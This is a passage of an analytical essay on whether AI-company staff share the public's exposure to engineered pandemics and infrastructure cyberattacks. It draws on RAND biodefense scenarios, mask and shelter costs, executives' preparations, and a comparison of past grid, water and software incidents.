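Office workers could avoid COVID-19 only because they knew about it. An engineered pathogen might give them more time than COVID-19 did, or none. *Physical Approaches to Civilian Biodefense*, a RAND report (Patel, Milton and colleagues, 2025), examines three scenarios called fast, silent and saturating. In each one, the pathogen kills everyone it infects, and the government and public respond almost perfectly. The researchers are not confident that such pathogens are biologically possible. They chose extreme cases to find out what defences would have to withstand, so the dates below are illustrations rather than forecasts.

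In the **fast** scenario, a lethal airborne disease spreads quickly, but doctors recognise the threat at the first death, soon after the first infection. Everyone then stays at home except about 16 million vital workers, who keep food, water, power and similar services running. Even so, cases among those workers double every 3.43 days, the rate researchers estimated for China's Hubei province after its lockdown in January 2020. Starting from one infection, the disease reaches half of the vital workers after about 23 doublings, on day 79.

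Most insiders would have plenty of warning. Few software engineers or investors would count as vital workers, although technicians who keep communications and data centres running might. An attacker could shorten the warning by infecting many people at once. A thousand simultaneous infections would skip about ten doublings and bring the halfway point forward by 34 days, to about day 45. People who could work from home and had enough food stored would still have time to isolate.

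In the **silent** scenario, the disease spreads for months or years before anyone has symptoms that doctors would notice. Nobody, including insiders, knows to take precautions, so cases double every 1.6 days and half of the US population has caught it by day 44. Because nobody is keeping away from other people, Patel and colleagues assume that vital workers are no more likely to catch it than anyone else. By the same reasoning, insiders' relative exposure would be close to 1.

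HIV is the nearest precedent. It was circulating by 1959, but doctors did not report the unusual illnesses that led to its discovery until 1981. HIV spreads far more slowly than an airborne virus, and Patel and colleagues are unsure whether any pathogen could combine such fast spread with such a long delay. They propose looking for unfamiliar genetic material in waste from aircraft at ten major international airports and in nasal swabs from 10,000 volunteers. Even a short warning would help a lot, because one week before the disease reached half of the population, only about 2.4% would have caught it.

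In a **saturating** pandemic, the pathogen multiplies and survives in the environment, so people can catch it without meeting anyone who is ill. Patel and colleagues treat this as a problem of protection rather than detection, and suggest fully enclosed suits and shelters with filtered air. Insiders might well hear about the outbreak early, but staying at home would not be enough if outside air carried the pathogen indoors. Most insiders could not obtain a suit or shelter quickly.

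The companies' locations could give their staff less of this time to prepare. OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters in San Francisco, and Google DeepMind has its in London. Both cities have major international airports, so an outbreak may reach them early. An attacker might also start an outbreak in these cities. The Geneva Centre for Security Policy's *Securing Civilisation Against Catastrophic Pandemics* (2023) describes a "Wildfire" pandemic in which somebody releases a lethal and very contagious pathogen in several travel hubs. In the simple model, early arrival does not change how many people eventually catch the disease.

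San Francisco acted early in 2020, which offset some of that disadvantage. *The SARS-CoV-2 pandemic*, an account of the city's contact tracing, records that the mayor declared an emergency on 25 February and ordered residents to shelter in place three weeks later. By then the city of 900,000 had 58 known cases and one known death. The true numbers were probably higher, since the city's public laboratory was running only about 260 tests a day.

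Some people in the region could use that time better than others. *Epidemiologic Findings from Case Investigations and Contact Tracing for First 200 Cases* reports that in Santa Clara County, which contains much of Silicon Valley, 89% of the Hispanic patients had jobs that required them to leave home, compared with 56% of the white non-Hispanic patients. Many of the Hispanic patients told investigators that they could not afford to lose the wages. These percentages describe people who had already fallen ill, so they do not measure anyone's risk, but they do show that people in the same county could differ in their ability to act on a warning.

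### Does the developers' risk rise with the public's?

A disease more lethal than COVID-19 would not necessarily make the risks to insiders and the public more equal. It would frighten people into taking precautions sooner, and those who could work from home would find it easiest to take them. In RAND's fast scenario, vital workers catch the disease while everyone else is indoors, so for the first few weeks the difference in infection risk between a bus driver and a programmer could be wider than it was in 2020.

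That advantage lasts only as long as other people keep working. Patel and colleagues trace how food depends on fertiliser, fertiliser on electricity, electricity on fuel, and fuel on transport. The RAND scenarios leave out the possibility that vital workers might also stay away because they are afraid or need to care for their families. GCSP warns that societies will collapse if too many essential workers die or refuse to work. An insider who had avoided infection would then run short of food and clean water like everyone else. COVID-19 did not test this because enough people kept going to work.

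An engineered pathogen could narrow the gap in other ways too. It might kill young adults as readily as old people, removing the advantage that age gave most technology workers. If it spread more easily than the original coronavirus, partial precautions would protect people less, as the final-size equation shows. If it spread undetected, insiders would not know to take precautions.

Insiders with low relative exposure could still face a serious risk, because a deadly pandemic raises everyone's chance of dying. Montazeri and Sandbrink (2023), in *Innovate and Stockpile*, cite death rates of 11% among people diagnosed with SARS, 32.7% for Middle East respiratory syndrome and 52.6% for avian influenza. If a disease with an *R*₀ of 2 killed 11% of those it infected and nothing stopped its spread, the average person would have almost a 9% chance of dying. An insider with a tenth of the usual contact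 would have a 1.6% chance, which is less than a fifth of the average but higher than the 1% that every insider faced in the pandemic imagined at the start. The death rates among diagnosed patients probably overstate the danger, since mild cases often go unrecorded.

The developers' risk rises in proportion to the public's. If AI doubles the probability of a given pandemic, it doubles the chance that the pandemic kills an insider and the chance that it kills anyone else. An insider with a relative exposure of 0.4 starts from a lower risk, so doubling it adds less. No company can arrange for the added danger to fall only on outsiders. The shared-fate argument is therefore right about pandemics on this point, though it is wrong about the anthrax letters.

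But a lower relative exposure would not change the conclusion about the $100 million safeguard imagined earlier. The safeguard was worth $1 million to 10,000 insiders at average risk and would be worth $400,000 at a relative exposure of 0.4, so their own safety would not justify the cost in either case.

How much insiders care about preventing a release also depends on what they expect to happen after one. In the silent scenario, prevention is almost the only thing that could save them, because they might already be infected by the time they heard of the disease. In the fast scenario, they can hope to hear of the outbreak in time to leave town. That hope weakens their motive for prevention, even if their escape plan would fail.

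## How well could money protect an insider from a pandemic?

To sit out a pandemic, an insider has to avoid breathing in the pathogen until the outbreak ends or a vaccine arrives. A respirator filters the air one person breathes, a shelter filters the air of a whole room, and a remote house keeps infected people at a distance. Almost anyone in a rich country can afford a respirator, so wealth makes more difference to where an insider can live, who works there and how long the supplies last.

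### Masks and their prices

A respirator's protection factor is the concentration of particles outside it divided by the concentration inside. With a factor of 100, the wearer inhales a hundredth as many particles as an unprotected person. Most particles that get in leak around the edge of the mask rather than through the filter, so a good fit matters more than a better filter.

The table gives rough retail prices. Most of the protection factors come from Patel and colleagues, who list the factor US regulators assign to each type of equipment and the average range in tests where people wore it while imitating work. The figure for suits comes from the shelter designer Ulrik Horn in *Last Line of Defense*.

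| Equipment | Price | Regulators' factor | Factor in tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disposable N95 mask | $0.50–$1 | 10 | 100–1,000 |
| Reusable rubber half-mask | $20–$80 | 10 | 100–1,000 |
| Powered respirator, which blows filtered air to the wearer | $600–$2,500 | 25, or 1,000 if the maker proves it | 100–1,000 with a loose facepiece, 10,000–100,000 with a hood |
| Full suit with its own air supply | $2,000–$10,000 | not listed | over 50,000 |

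The two columns of factors differ so much because regulators want a number that about 95% of wearers will reach at work, including people whose masks fit badly, while the test results are averages. N95 masks probably protect less in daily use than their range suggests, and some estimates put their protection factor between 10 and 100. The evidence for reusable half-masks is firmer. Patel and colleagues cite tests by the US government's workplace safety institute in which some models averaged a factor of 200 with ordinary N95-grade filters.

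A reusable half-mask that cuts exposure more than a hundredfold costs about $50, or $25 in bulk, and works no better for a rich buyer than for anyone else. Buying early matters more than being rich, because shops would run out soon after an alarm. Patel and colleagues know of no evidence that the United States has enough suitable half-masks even for its vital workers. An insider could buy one in advance and store it, since the facepieces typically last five to ten years and the filters two to five.

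### How much protection a mask gives over a whole outbreak

In the uncontrolled outbreak described earlier, with an *R*₀ of 3, a tenfold cut in exposure still left a 25% risk of infection. By the same formula, a hundredfold cut leaves a risk of 1 − exp(−0.0282), or about 3%. The insider's relative exposure would be about 0.03, far below the 0.4 estimated from California's COVID-19 deaths.

This calculation favors the insider in several ways. It assumes that protection begins before the insider meets anybody infectious and stays equally good until the outbreak ends. It leaves out infection through the eyes or from contaminated hands, and it treats the risk as proportional to the number of particles inhaled when that number is small. But it is too pessimistic in assuming that nobody else takes precautions. A frightened public would stay at home, which would slow the outbreak and make the insider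 safer.

The most doubtful assumption is that people wear their masks all the time, since they have to take them off to eat, drink and wash. Suppose an insider wears a factor-100 respirator for 95% of their potential exposure and no mask for the other 5%. The remaining exposure is 0.05 + 0.95/100, or about 6% of normal, so the respirator cuts exposure seventeenfold instead of a hundredfold, and the infection risk is 15%. A powered hood with a factor of 10,000 would lower the risk only to 13%, because nearly all of the remaining exposure comes from the time without a mask.

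An insider who already owns a good half-mask therefore gains little from a more expensive one, but a great deal from having somewhere safe to take it off. For a disease that spreads from person to person, an ordinary home is good enough if everyone in it is uninfected and nobody visits. Money makes this isolation easier, because a family with a large house and a full pantry can avoid other people for months, which is much harder for someone who shares a small flat with three colleagues.

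### Shelters with filtered air

In RAND's saturating scenario, avoiding other people would not be enough to protect an insider. Mirror bacteria, which nobody has yet made, are the usual example of a pathogen that could cause this scenario. Their molecules would be mirror images of those in natural bacteria, so immune systems and the predators that normally limit bacterial numbers might fail to recognise them.

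Horn's proposed defence is an inflatable plastic room inside a building such as a garage or warehouse. A fan supplies air through several filters in a row and keeps the pressure inside the room slightly higher than outside. Air then blows outward through any small hole, which should stop particles from drifting in. The building protects the room from gusts strong enough to overcome that pressure.

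Horn wants a 99% chance that no bacteria get through the filters in a year. He takes the highest concentration measured in dust storms, about 10 million bacteria per cubic metre, and assumes the air stays at that concentration all year. Four people would need nearly 100,000 cubic metres of air, which would contain about 10¹² bacteria. The filters must therefore let through no more than one bacterium in 100 trillion (10¹⁴).

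Patel and colleagues calculate that a vital worker would need a combined protection factor of about 10⁸ from shelters and masks over a year, roughly a million times smaller than Horn's estimate. Their number is lower because they assume the air holds, on average, a thousandth as many bacteria, count one person's breathing instead of a generous air supply for four, and accept an average of one infectious dose per worker, where Horn accepts a hundredth of a dose for the whole shelter. The two estimates are not independent, since Horn is also an author of the RAND report. Nobody knows how common mirror bacteria would become outdoors, so choosing between the estimates largely means deciding how much risk to accept.

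Horn estimates that the materials for a year of protection would cost $46,400 for six people, or $7,733 each.

| Item | Cost |
|---|---|
| Solar panels, batteries and other power supply | $12,000 |
| Plastic room | $10,300 |
| Stored food for six people | $7,200 |
| Equipment to sterilise people and objects entering | $5,000 |
| Water system, without a well | $4,000 |
| Filters and ducts | $3,900 |
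| Waste system | $2,000 |
| One protective suit | $2,000 |

The prices for the plastic room and the filters come from suppliers, but Horn estimated those for the water and waste systems himself. The first commercial version would hold only four people, and the same list, with food for four, comes to $11,000 per person. The list includes only one suit and leaves out labour, company overheads, furniture and the surrounding building. Its power estimate assumes a sunny place that needs no air conditioning. An insider who ordered a finished shelter would pay considerably more. Horn has started a company that may sell such shelters, though he also says that most effort should go into preventing mirror bacteria.

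The more serious dispute is whether the shelters would work. Filters in series have a good record. Horn reports that in tests at the Los Alamos laboratory, filters for plutonium dust reduced it by a factor of 10¹² on average and 10¹⁰ in the worst case. But he found no experiment that tested the pressurised room itself at the level of protection he needs, so he relies on calculations and the opinion of a professor of cleanroom engineering.

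One critic of Horn's proposal warned that the seal around a filter might leak, the plastic might tear, or a dead battery could stop the fan and let the pressure drop. The critic also asked how anyone could test a shelter for bacteria when the people inside are covered with them. Horn answered that engineers can test it with harmless particles the size of bacteria, that the duct layout makes most leaks blow outward, and that backup power would take over if the battery failed. He compared the shelters to lifeboats and said he would count it a success if 70% of them worked in a crisis.

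Horn's answer on particles is convincing for the filters and the walls, but less so for the door and the waste pipe, which people would use every day and which Horn himself considers hard problems. The US National Academies describe a building where two floors receive filtered air at raised pressure and people who might be contaminated enter through a decontamination airlock. A central part of the work there was finding and closing leaks to the outside and to the floors below. Finding every leak is harder for a family with an inflatable room in the garage. A 70% chance that the shelter works may also look much worse to a buyer than to a government protecting thousands of people.

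Horn does not recommend these shelters for a fast or silent pandemic because he thinks other defences work better. Patel and colleagues advise the US government to build and test prototypes before relying on them. Therefore, even a very rich insider cannot yet buy proven protection against an organism that persists outdoors.

### What some AI executives have prepared

Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, has the best-documented preparations. Tad Friend profiled him in The New Yorker in October 2016, when Altman ran the start-up investor Y Combinator and co-chaired OpenAI. In a passage of the profile, *Sam Altman's Manifest Destiny*, quoted by the news site SFist, Altman tells a start-up's founders that he prepares for survival as a hobby. He said he had guns, gold, batteries, water, antibiotics, potassium iodide and Israeli military gas masks, as well as land at Big Sur, on the California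 coast, that he could fly to.

Altman gave a pandemic as one of his reasons. He mentioned a Dutch laboratory that had made bird flu more contagious, and said the chance of someone releasing a lethal synthetic virus within twenty years was now above zero. He also worried about nuclear war and AI attacking people. Friend reported that Altman also planned, in a pandemic, to fly with the investor Peter Thiel to Thiel's house in New Zealand.

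Only some of these supplies would help against a virus. Gas masks would help if they fitted well and had working filters, as would water and a place far from other people. Potassium iodide protects the thyroid from radioactive iodine but does nothing against infection. Antibiotics do not kill viruses, though they can treat bacterial infections that follow. Altman had equipped himself for several disasters, but nothing in the quoted passages indicates that he had the filtered air or live-in staff that a long isolation might require.

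In a 2025 podcast interview, Altman said that he had basements of heavily reinforced concrete, but nothing he would call a bunker. Wired reported in December 2023 that Mark Zuckerberg, whose company, Meta, also trains advanced AI models, planned an underground shelter of about 5,000 square feet at his estate on the Hawaiian island of Kauai. The shelter would have its own energy and food supplies. When asked in 2024 whether he was building a doomsday bunker, Zuckerberg said no and compared the space to a basement.

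It is well established that these rooms exist, but not what they are for. Both men have an interest in making them sound ordinary, and journalists in making them sound sinister. An underground room is useful in a hurricane or a burglary as well as in a war. It protects against an airborne pathogen no better than a closed house does unless it also has filtered air, and neither man has described any. This evidence doesn't support stories of executives waiting out a plague in sealed bunkers.

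### How private protection fails

A shelter protects insiders only if they learn of the outbreak in time to use it. If the insider planning a hundredfold cut learns of it when one person in ten has caught the disease, the total risk of infection is about 12% instead of 3%, because until then the insider has taken the same risks as everyone else. If the news comes when half the population has caught it, the risk is 51%, nearly all of it from the time before the insider took precautions. Wealth might buy private testing or better-informed doctors, but in RAND's silent scenario doctors would have no symptoms to notice.

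Other people in the household can also undo the protection. A large estate needs guards, cooks and somebody to repair the generator. If ten people live there, each with the same hundredfold cut in exposure, and any one of them who catches the disease would infect the rest, the chance of an outbreak in the household is 1 − exp(−10 × 0.0282), or 25%. That is the same risk as for someone who lives alone and cuts exposure only tenfold. A guard who goes home every night is a much greater danger, because with half the usual contact, that guard would have a 76% chance of infection.

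Protecting the staff as carefully as the owner means housing them on the estate, probably with their families, which adds people to feed and more chances of infection. It also gives the owner less control, since guards who fear for their own children may leave or let relatives in. Masks are an inexpensive way to reduce the risk if they filter exhaled as well as inhaled air. If a guard and the owner both wear masks that cut particles by a factor of 100 in each direction, the particles passing between them fall by a factor of up to 10,000.

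The same logic applies to the workers who supply the estate with food and electricity. Patel and colleagues estimate that half-masks for all 16 million vital workers in the United States would cost $400 million if the government bought them over several years, or $800 million if it bought them in a hurry. Air filters for those workers' buildings would cost another $500 million to $1 billion. Zuckerberg could pay for all of this. For an insider who fears that society will break down, it might be a better purchase than a larger shelter, but nearly all the benefit would go to other people.

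A refuge abroad helps only people who can reach it in time. New Zealand closed its borders to almost everyone except citizens and residents on 19 March 2020, eight days after the World Health Organization called COVID-19 a pandemic. Thiel has been a New Zealand citizen since 2011 and could still have entered. An American friend without residence rights would probably have had to arrive before the closure or find an official willing to make an exception. The flight also needs a pilot, fuel and somewhere to land, and an infected passenger would carry the disease there.

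Small failures accumulate if the retreat has to last for years. Patel and colleagues assume that everyone in the United States could have a vaccine 130 days after detection, but they call that goal ambitious and note that scientists have failed for decades to develop effective vaccines against many pathogens. At Horn's price of $1,200 a year, storing food for 130 days would cost about $430 per person. A rich family could also afford food for five years, but over that time filters clog, seals turn brittle, people need surgery, and the companies that make spare parts may have closed.

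An organism that persists outdoors would cause nearly all of these problems at once. In RAND's saturating scenario, people must shelter for at least a year, and plants and animals die as well. Horn expects survivors would need to go outside in protective suits, but the best suits he found provide far less protection than his shelters are meant to. He regards shelters as a way to keep people alive until somebody works out how to live outside again, and no private household could work that out alone.

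### Does preparation weaken the motive to prevent an attack?

Altman's 2016 remarks show that at least one leading insider took the threat of an engineered virus seriously enough to spend money preparing for it, but they give little indication of how likely he thought it was. A $1 million retreat would take only a thousandth of a $1 billion fortune, so even a very small chance of disaster might justify buying one. He may also have made some of the purchases for enjoyment, since he mentioned his survival supplies alongside racing cars and flying rented planes.

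Having supplies does not guarantee that their owner is less exposed to a pandemic. That depends on warning, on other people and on whether the equipment works. But misplaced faith in a shelter can still weaken the owner's motive to prevent a pandemic, as can the hope of leaving town in time.

The pandemic imagined at the start gives an insider at average risk a one-in-10,000 chance of dying next year. Removing that risk is worth $1,000 if a life is valued at $10 million. If a half-mask and some stored food, which cost about $480 in total, removed 90% of the risk, they would be worth $900 in the first year. The company's $100 million safeguard would cost each of the 10,000 insiders $10,000 but be worth $100 to each, or $10 to an insider who already had the mask and food.

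The 90% figure is an assumption. It would be far too high for a silent or saturating pandemic, but it is plausible for a fast one if other people keep essential services running. In that case, private protection gives insiders more for their money than prevention does, and buying it makes prevention worth even less to them.

Ordinary staff could use most of the cheap protections. An AI company could buy a half-mask for each of 10,000 insiders for about $500,000, and an engineer who works on a laptop can stay at home as easily as the chief executive can. But few engineers have a remote place to go, such as their own land at Big Sur or a friend's house in New Zealand, and some live with children or flatmates who would go on meeting other people. Data centre technicians and guards would still have to go to work.

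## Whom do cyberattacks on infrastructure harm?

A cyberattack on a power company harms only the people who depend on that company or on something that runs on its electricity, whereas a contagious disease can spread to almost anyone on Earth. The number of insiders a cyberattack reaches therefore depends on how far the damage spreads beyond the first computers the attackers break. The table lists eight attacks and two accidents (CrowdStrike and the Iberian blackout), which give a rough idea of how far the effects of a single fault can spread.

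| Event | Where | What stopped | How long | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine, December 2015 | Three regions | Power to about 225,000 customers | 1–6 hours | – |
| Ukraine, December 2016 | Kyiv | About a fifth of the city's power | About an hour | – |
| NotPetya, June 2017 | Ukraine, then companies in some 60 countries | Office computers, ports, factories | Days to weeks | Over $10 billion |
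| Colonial Pipeline, May 2021 | US South and East Coast | A pipeline carrying about 45% of the East Coast's fuel | 5 days | $4.4 million ransom, plus shortages |
| Change Healthcare, February 2024 | United States | Insurance claims and many prescriptions | Weeks to months | About $3 billion to its owner |
| CrowdStrike failure, July 2024 | Worldwide | 8.5 million computers | Hours to days | $5.4 billion to the largest US companies |
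| Iberian blackout, April 2025 | Spain and Portugal | Power to over 50 million people | Up to about 16 hours | About €1.6 billion in Spain |
| Poland, December 2025 | Over 30 energy sites | Remote control of wind and solar farms, one turbine | Customers kept heat and power | – |
| US water systems, July 2026 | At least 12 states | Pumps and automatic controls | A few hours in the best-documented case | – |
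| Supermarket refrigeration, October and November 2026 | France, then nine other countries | Fridges and freezers | A night or two per wave | Millions of euros of food |

### What keeps an attack local

Blackouts often stop at the edge of a grid. The generators on a grid have to turn in step, and automatic switches disconnect any line or station whose voltage or frequency strays too far, before it burns out. Each disconnection puts more strain on what remains, so a local fault can black out a whole country. But the same switches cut the links to neighbouring grids. When voltage rose out of control in Spain in April 2025, the lines to France disconnected within seconds. Mainland Spain and Portugal went dark, while France lost power only briefly in a small area near the border. Investigators found no sign of a cyberattack.

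The mainland United States has three main grids (eastern, western and Texan) with only weak links between them. San Francisco is on the western grid, so a blackout that began in New York could not cascade there. Great Britain has its own grid, and its cables to the continent carry direct current, so the grids they connect don't have to be synchronized. An attacker would have to hit two separate systems to black out San Francisco and London at the same time.

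An electric utility usually serves only part of a country. In December 2015, after months of preparation, hackers working for Russia broke into three distribution companies and cut the power in parts of Ukraine. They took over the operators' screens and opened the switches at about 30 substations. Engineers drove out and closed the switches by hand, restoring power to everyone within six hours. The hackers had also wrecked the devices that let the companies control their substations remotely, so staff had to run the substations by hand for months, but customers still had electricity.

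American water utilities coped in much the same way in July 2026. NPR's *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front* (2026) reports that hackers stopped the pump in Braham, a Minnesota town of about 1,700 people, and that a storage tank supplied the town during the couple of hours workers took to restart the pump manually. Hackers attacked more than 30 water systems in the state, including Braham's, on 26 and 27 July, though officials could not say at the time how many had been disrupted. The Hacker News' *Coordinated Cyberattack Targets 30+ Minnesota Water Systems as One Plant Goes Offline* (2026) describes three more cities that kept their services going, one by running its equipment manually. ABC News' *At least 12 states face cyberattacks on their water systems, sources say* (2026) reported that the attacks had reached a dozen states by early August, still without widespread disruption.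 Officials suspected Iran but had not confirmed its involvement.

Rob Lee, who runs the industrial security firm Dragos, told NPR he could not recall so many targets suffering operational effects at once, which implies that even a few dozen simultaneous failures are unusual. The United States has 152,000 public water systems, according to CBS News' *America's water systems are getting hacked amid security gaps*. Many have poor defences, but they are separate from one another, so disabling one does not affect the next town's supply.

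Differences between control systems slow attackers down too. On 29 December 2025, hackers attacked at least 30 Polish wind and solar farms. They had to disable each make of equipment differently, according to the *Energy Sector Incident Report* by CERT Polska, the country's computer emergency team. They loaded corrupted software onto one manufacturer's controllers, deleted the files on another's, and reset a third company's communication devices to an unreachable address. Most of this was easy because the equipment still had its factory passwords. Where someone had changed the password on a control computer, the attackers failed to guess it. The farms kept generating power, although grid operators could no longer control them remotely, and the grid would have stayed stable even if all of them had stopped.

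The same attackers came closer to harming people at a plant that heats the homes of nearly half a million customers. They had probably been inside its network for months, and they struck during cold, snowy weather, but security software blocked the program they had planted to erase its computers. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Report of the December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026) disclosed an attack on a second plant, which heats the homes of 50,000 people. The hackers stopped a turbine there, but the operators reacted quickly enough to keep the heat on. Good staff are a less dependable protection than a grid boundary, since a smaller crew or one working in worse conditions might not have kept the heat on.

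Manual control also doesn't help if the machinery is broken. In 2007, engineers at Idaho National Laboratory showed that commands alone could destroy a machine. They repeatedly disconnected a diesel generator from the grid and reconnected it out of step until the strain tore it apart. The 2016 cyberattack on Kyiv may have had a similar aim. Joe Slowik, then an analyst at Dragos, argued in 2019 that the hackers had tried to disable protective equipment so that engineers would damage the grid when they turned the power back on. That part of the attack failed, but if it had worked, some repairs could have taken months or years because manufacturers build large transformers to order.

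In a smaller case of slow recovery, suspected Iranian hackers shut down a British power plant for four days in July 2026. A minister described it as a small-scale generator, and the attack did not noticeably affect the national supply, according to Help Net Security's *Suspected Iran-linked attack knocked UK power plant offline for days* (2026).

### What lets an attack spread

NotPetya avoided most of these limits because it attacked ordinary office computers. Russian military hackers hid it in an update to an accounting program that companies in Ukraine used to file their taxes. Once inside a network, it spread on its own, using stolen passwords and a flaw in Windows, and scrambled the data on each computer it infected. It reached offices abroad through companies' internal networks. The shipping company Maersk had to reinstall 4,000 servers and 45,000 computers. A White House estimate put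 the total damage above $10 billion, but no city outside Ukraine lost its power or water.

CrowdStrike, a security company, caused almost as much disruption by mistake. Its software has deep access to Windows so that it can catch intruders, and a faulty update in July 2024 made computers crash every time they started. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but by then 8.5 million machines had failed, less than 1% of all Windows computers by Microsoft's estimate. Technicians had to repair many of them one at a time. The insurer Parametrix estimated losses of $5.4 billion, counting only the 500 largest US companies and leaving out Microsoft. An attacker who controlled such an update could have erased the machines instead of crashing them, which would probably have done more damage.

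A failure at a shared supplier can spread to its customers without any self-copying code. Change Healthcare passes insurance claims between American doctors, pharmacies and insurers. Its owner, UnitedHealth, disconnected the systems after criminals got in through a login page that asked only for a password. In a survey by the American Hospital Association, 74% of hospitals said patient care had suffered directly. Colonial Pipeline likewise shut down its own pipeline after criminals locked its office computers, in case the intrusion spread. Panic buying then emptied petrol stations across the South-East.

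In November 2026, a compromise of one software supplier, Optimizely, affected websites in dozens of countries. A security executive quoted in *Map shows countries hit by cyberattacks this month* (Trapnell, 2026) pointed out that a single compromised supplier makes a map of attacks look much worse than the number of incidents justifies.

The refrigeration attacks are more worrying because they involved both a shared supplier and physical machinery. In October 2026, hackers warmed fridges and freezers in about 700 French shops to as much as 50°C. Three weeks later, a second wave affected at least nine other countries, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Top 10 Cyber-Attacks of 2026*. However, few shops in any one place lost their stock, so customers could walk to another shop. AFP's *Fridge cyberattack hits supermarkets across Europe forcing food disposal* (2026) reported that about 15 of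 Carrefour's 700 stores in Belgium and six of around 800 Coop stores in Sweden were affected.

The head of France's cybersecurity agency told the Senate that the same equipment also keeps vaccines and hazardous materials cold, according to The National Wales' *Hackers hijack supermarket fridges across Europe*. France blamed the first wave on a unit of Iran's Revolutionary Guards and said the intruders had exploited basic security failures.

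Until 2026, the attacks that spread furthest mostly disabled office computers, while attacks on machinery stayed local because each site took so much preparation. AI could make attacks on machinery more widespread, because much of the preparation consists of studying unfamiliar equipment and writing code for it, which models do well. One model has already taken over a simulated industrial network. The National Wales describes a programmer who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, to work out how a brand of robot vacuum cleaner communicates, and who reportedly gained control of almost 7,000 of them. Snyder's *Time To Get Prepared?* quotes an article saying that five US agencies warned in August 2026 of hackers using AI-written scripts against Siemens industrial controllers. Neither case involved a blackout, but both suggest that unusual equipment will protect a site less than it used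 to.

### Which of these would have reached San Francisco or London?

None of the power cuts in the table reached San Francisco or London, and neither did the Colonial shutdown, because the pipeline runs from Texas to the New York area. Change Healthcare's failure affected pharmacies and clinics across the United States, including San Francisco's, but not those in London. NotPetya left staff at some London companies, including the advertising group WPP, unable to use their computers for a while. The CrowdStrike failure affected both cities, cancelling flights and cutting many English family doctors off from their patients' records.

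The outages of November 2026 also affected insiders. *What a doomsday cyberattack could look like* (Skinner, 2026) lists a daylong Microsoft failure and a halt to flights across the United States, though officials found no evidence that hackers caused them. An insider could have missed a flight and lost a day's email. *Timeline of major 2026 cyberattacks as threats surge* (Stevenson, 2026) reports that Britain's welfare department took down its online benefits and pensions services the same month after a cyber incident. Very few of the many Londoners who depend on those services work for Google DeepMind.

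An insider's relative exposure to a regional blackout depends almost entirely on the region. If attackers chose places at random, in proportion to population, insiders would be as likely as anyone else to lose power, and their relative exposure would be 1. Suppose instead that attackers target the San Francisco Bay Area, which has about 7.7 million people, and that half of all insiders live there. The blackout would affect half the insiders and less than 0.1% of humanity, a relative exposure of over 500. A blackout in Warsaw would affect almost no insiders, so their relative exposure would be close to 0.

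Some attackers may choose targets in order to hurt the AI industry. Jake Braun, a former White House cyber official, told NPR that Iran was using the water attacks partly to show that it could cut off water to American data centres. This was his interpretation, and nobody had officially attributed the attacks. But if AI companies become military targets, their staff will be more exposed than the general population, and the shared-fate argument will be stronger for cyberattacks than the table suggests.

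### Who dies when the power stays off

Losing power is rarely fatal to a healthy adult. In August 2003 a blackout covered much of the north-eastern United States and Ontario, and most of New York City had power again after about a day. *Lights Out* (Anderson and Bell, 2012) estimated that deaths in the city rose by 28%, or about 90 additional deaths. New York had about eight million residents, so the average resident's added risk of death was roughly one in 90,000. Most of the additional deaths were from disease rather than accidents.

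Power outages are deadlier in cold weather. Texas officials attributed 246 deaths to the winter storm of February 2021, when millions of homes lost electricity, and about two thirds of those deaths were from exposure to cold. A cyberattack on a hospital can kill patients without causing a blackout. In a ransomware attack, criminals lock a victim's computers and demand payment. Hannah Neprash and two colleagues at the University of Minnesota estimated in *Hacked to Pieces?* (2023) that such attacks killed between 42 and 67 hospital patients covered by Medicare, the US insurance scheme mainly for people over 65, from 2016 to 2021. The figures are statistical estimates because death certificates seldom list a delayed scan or a missing record.

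The best modern evidence on a very long outage comes from Puerto Rico. Hurricane Maria destroyed most of the island's grid in September 2017, and some homes waited almost a year for power. Researchers at George Washington University estimated 2,975 excess deaths in about the first five months. The risk of death stayed high longest in poor areas and among older men. The storm itself, flooding or blocked roads caused some of the excess deaths, so the figure overstates how many people a blackout alone would kill on an island of 3.3 million.

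The 2,975 deaths after Hurricane Maria were about 0.09% of Puerto Rico's population. If all 10,000 insiders lived in a region hit by an equally deadly disaster and were as vulnerable as the average Puerto Rican, about nine would die. The pandemic imagined at the start, which killed 1% of humanity, would kill 100. Most insiders are younger and richer than the people who died after Maria. No study gives the risk for technology workers, but if it were a quarter of the average, two or three would die.

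Suppose the chance of such a disaster in their region were 1% a year, a deliberately high guess, and one company's safeguards could cut that chance by a tenth. If insiders were of average vulnerability, the safeguards would reduce each one's risk of death by about one in 1.1 million. At $10 million a life, that reduction is worth $9 to each insider, or $90,000 altogether. The equivalent total for the pandemic was $1 million, against a cost of $100 million.

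### What a household can do about it

An insider caught in a regional blackout can leave, and the power is usually on a few hours' drive away. Escaping a pandemic is much harder, because a traveller may carry the disease along or find the border closed. The insider also doesn't need much warning of a blackout, since a healthy household, unlike a patient on a ventilator at home, can wait a day to see whether the power returns.

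Staying put is affordable for a while. A portable generator costs around $1,000, and a battery that can run a house's essentials costs perhaps $10,000 to $15,000 installed. US officials advise storing a gallon of water per person per day, so a family of four needs 56 gallons for two weeks. Such preparation is no longer limited to rich survivalists. In November 2026 the British government urged households to stockpile water, food and batteries, according to HeadTopics' *Wave of IT outages and cyberattacks raises alarm as vulnerabilities surge*.

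Home generators can cause carbon monoxide poisoning. During the Iberian blackout, three members of a family in north-western Spain died of it, apparently from a generator they were running at home, and the Texas count includes deaths from the same gas. People in city flats often have nowhere safe to put a generator. Fuel may also be hard to get, because petrol stations need electricity to run their pumps. A family that leaves on the first day with a full tank is therefore much better off than one that waits until the fifth.

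An insider who is in hospital on the day of the attack gains little from any of this. They may be able to pay for a transfer to another hospital, but that hospital may have the same supplier. Ransomware forced the University of Mississippi Medical Center's systems offline in February 2026, and its clinics took nine days to return to normal. Infosecurity Magazine reports that emergency departments stayed open, while staff cancelled outpatient operations and worked without electronic records.

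### When the damage would become shared

All of these escapes, and the recovery of the grid itself, rely on an undamaged area nearby. Most power stations need outside electricity to start, so engineers restart a dead grid from the few that do not, such as some hydroelectric plants, or from a neighbouring grid that still works. Spain used both methods in April 2025, drawing power from France and Morocco. If the neighbouring grids were down too, the restart would take longer, and hospitals, water pumps and telephone masts would use up their batteries and diesel. Delivering more fuel would need working pumps, drivers and some way to pay. A long attack across several regions could therefore be far worse than several local ones combined, and driving away would no longer help.

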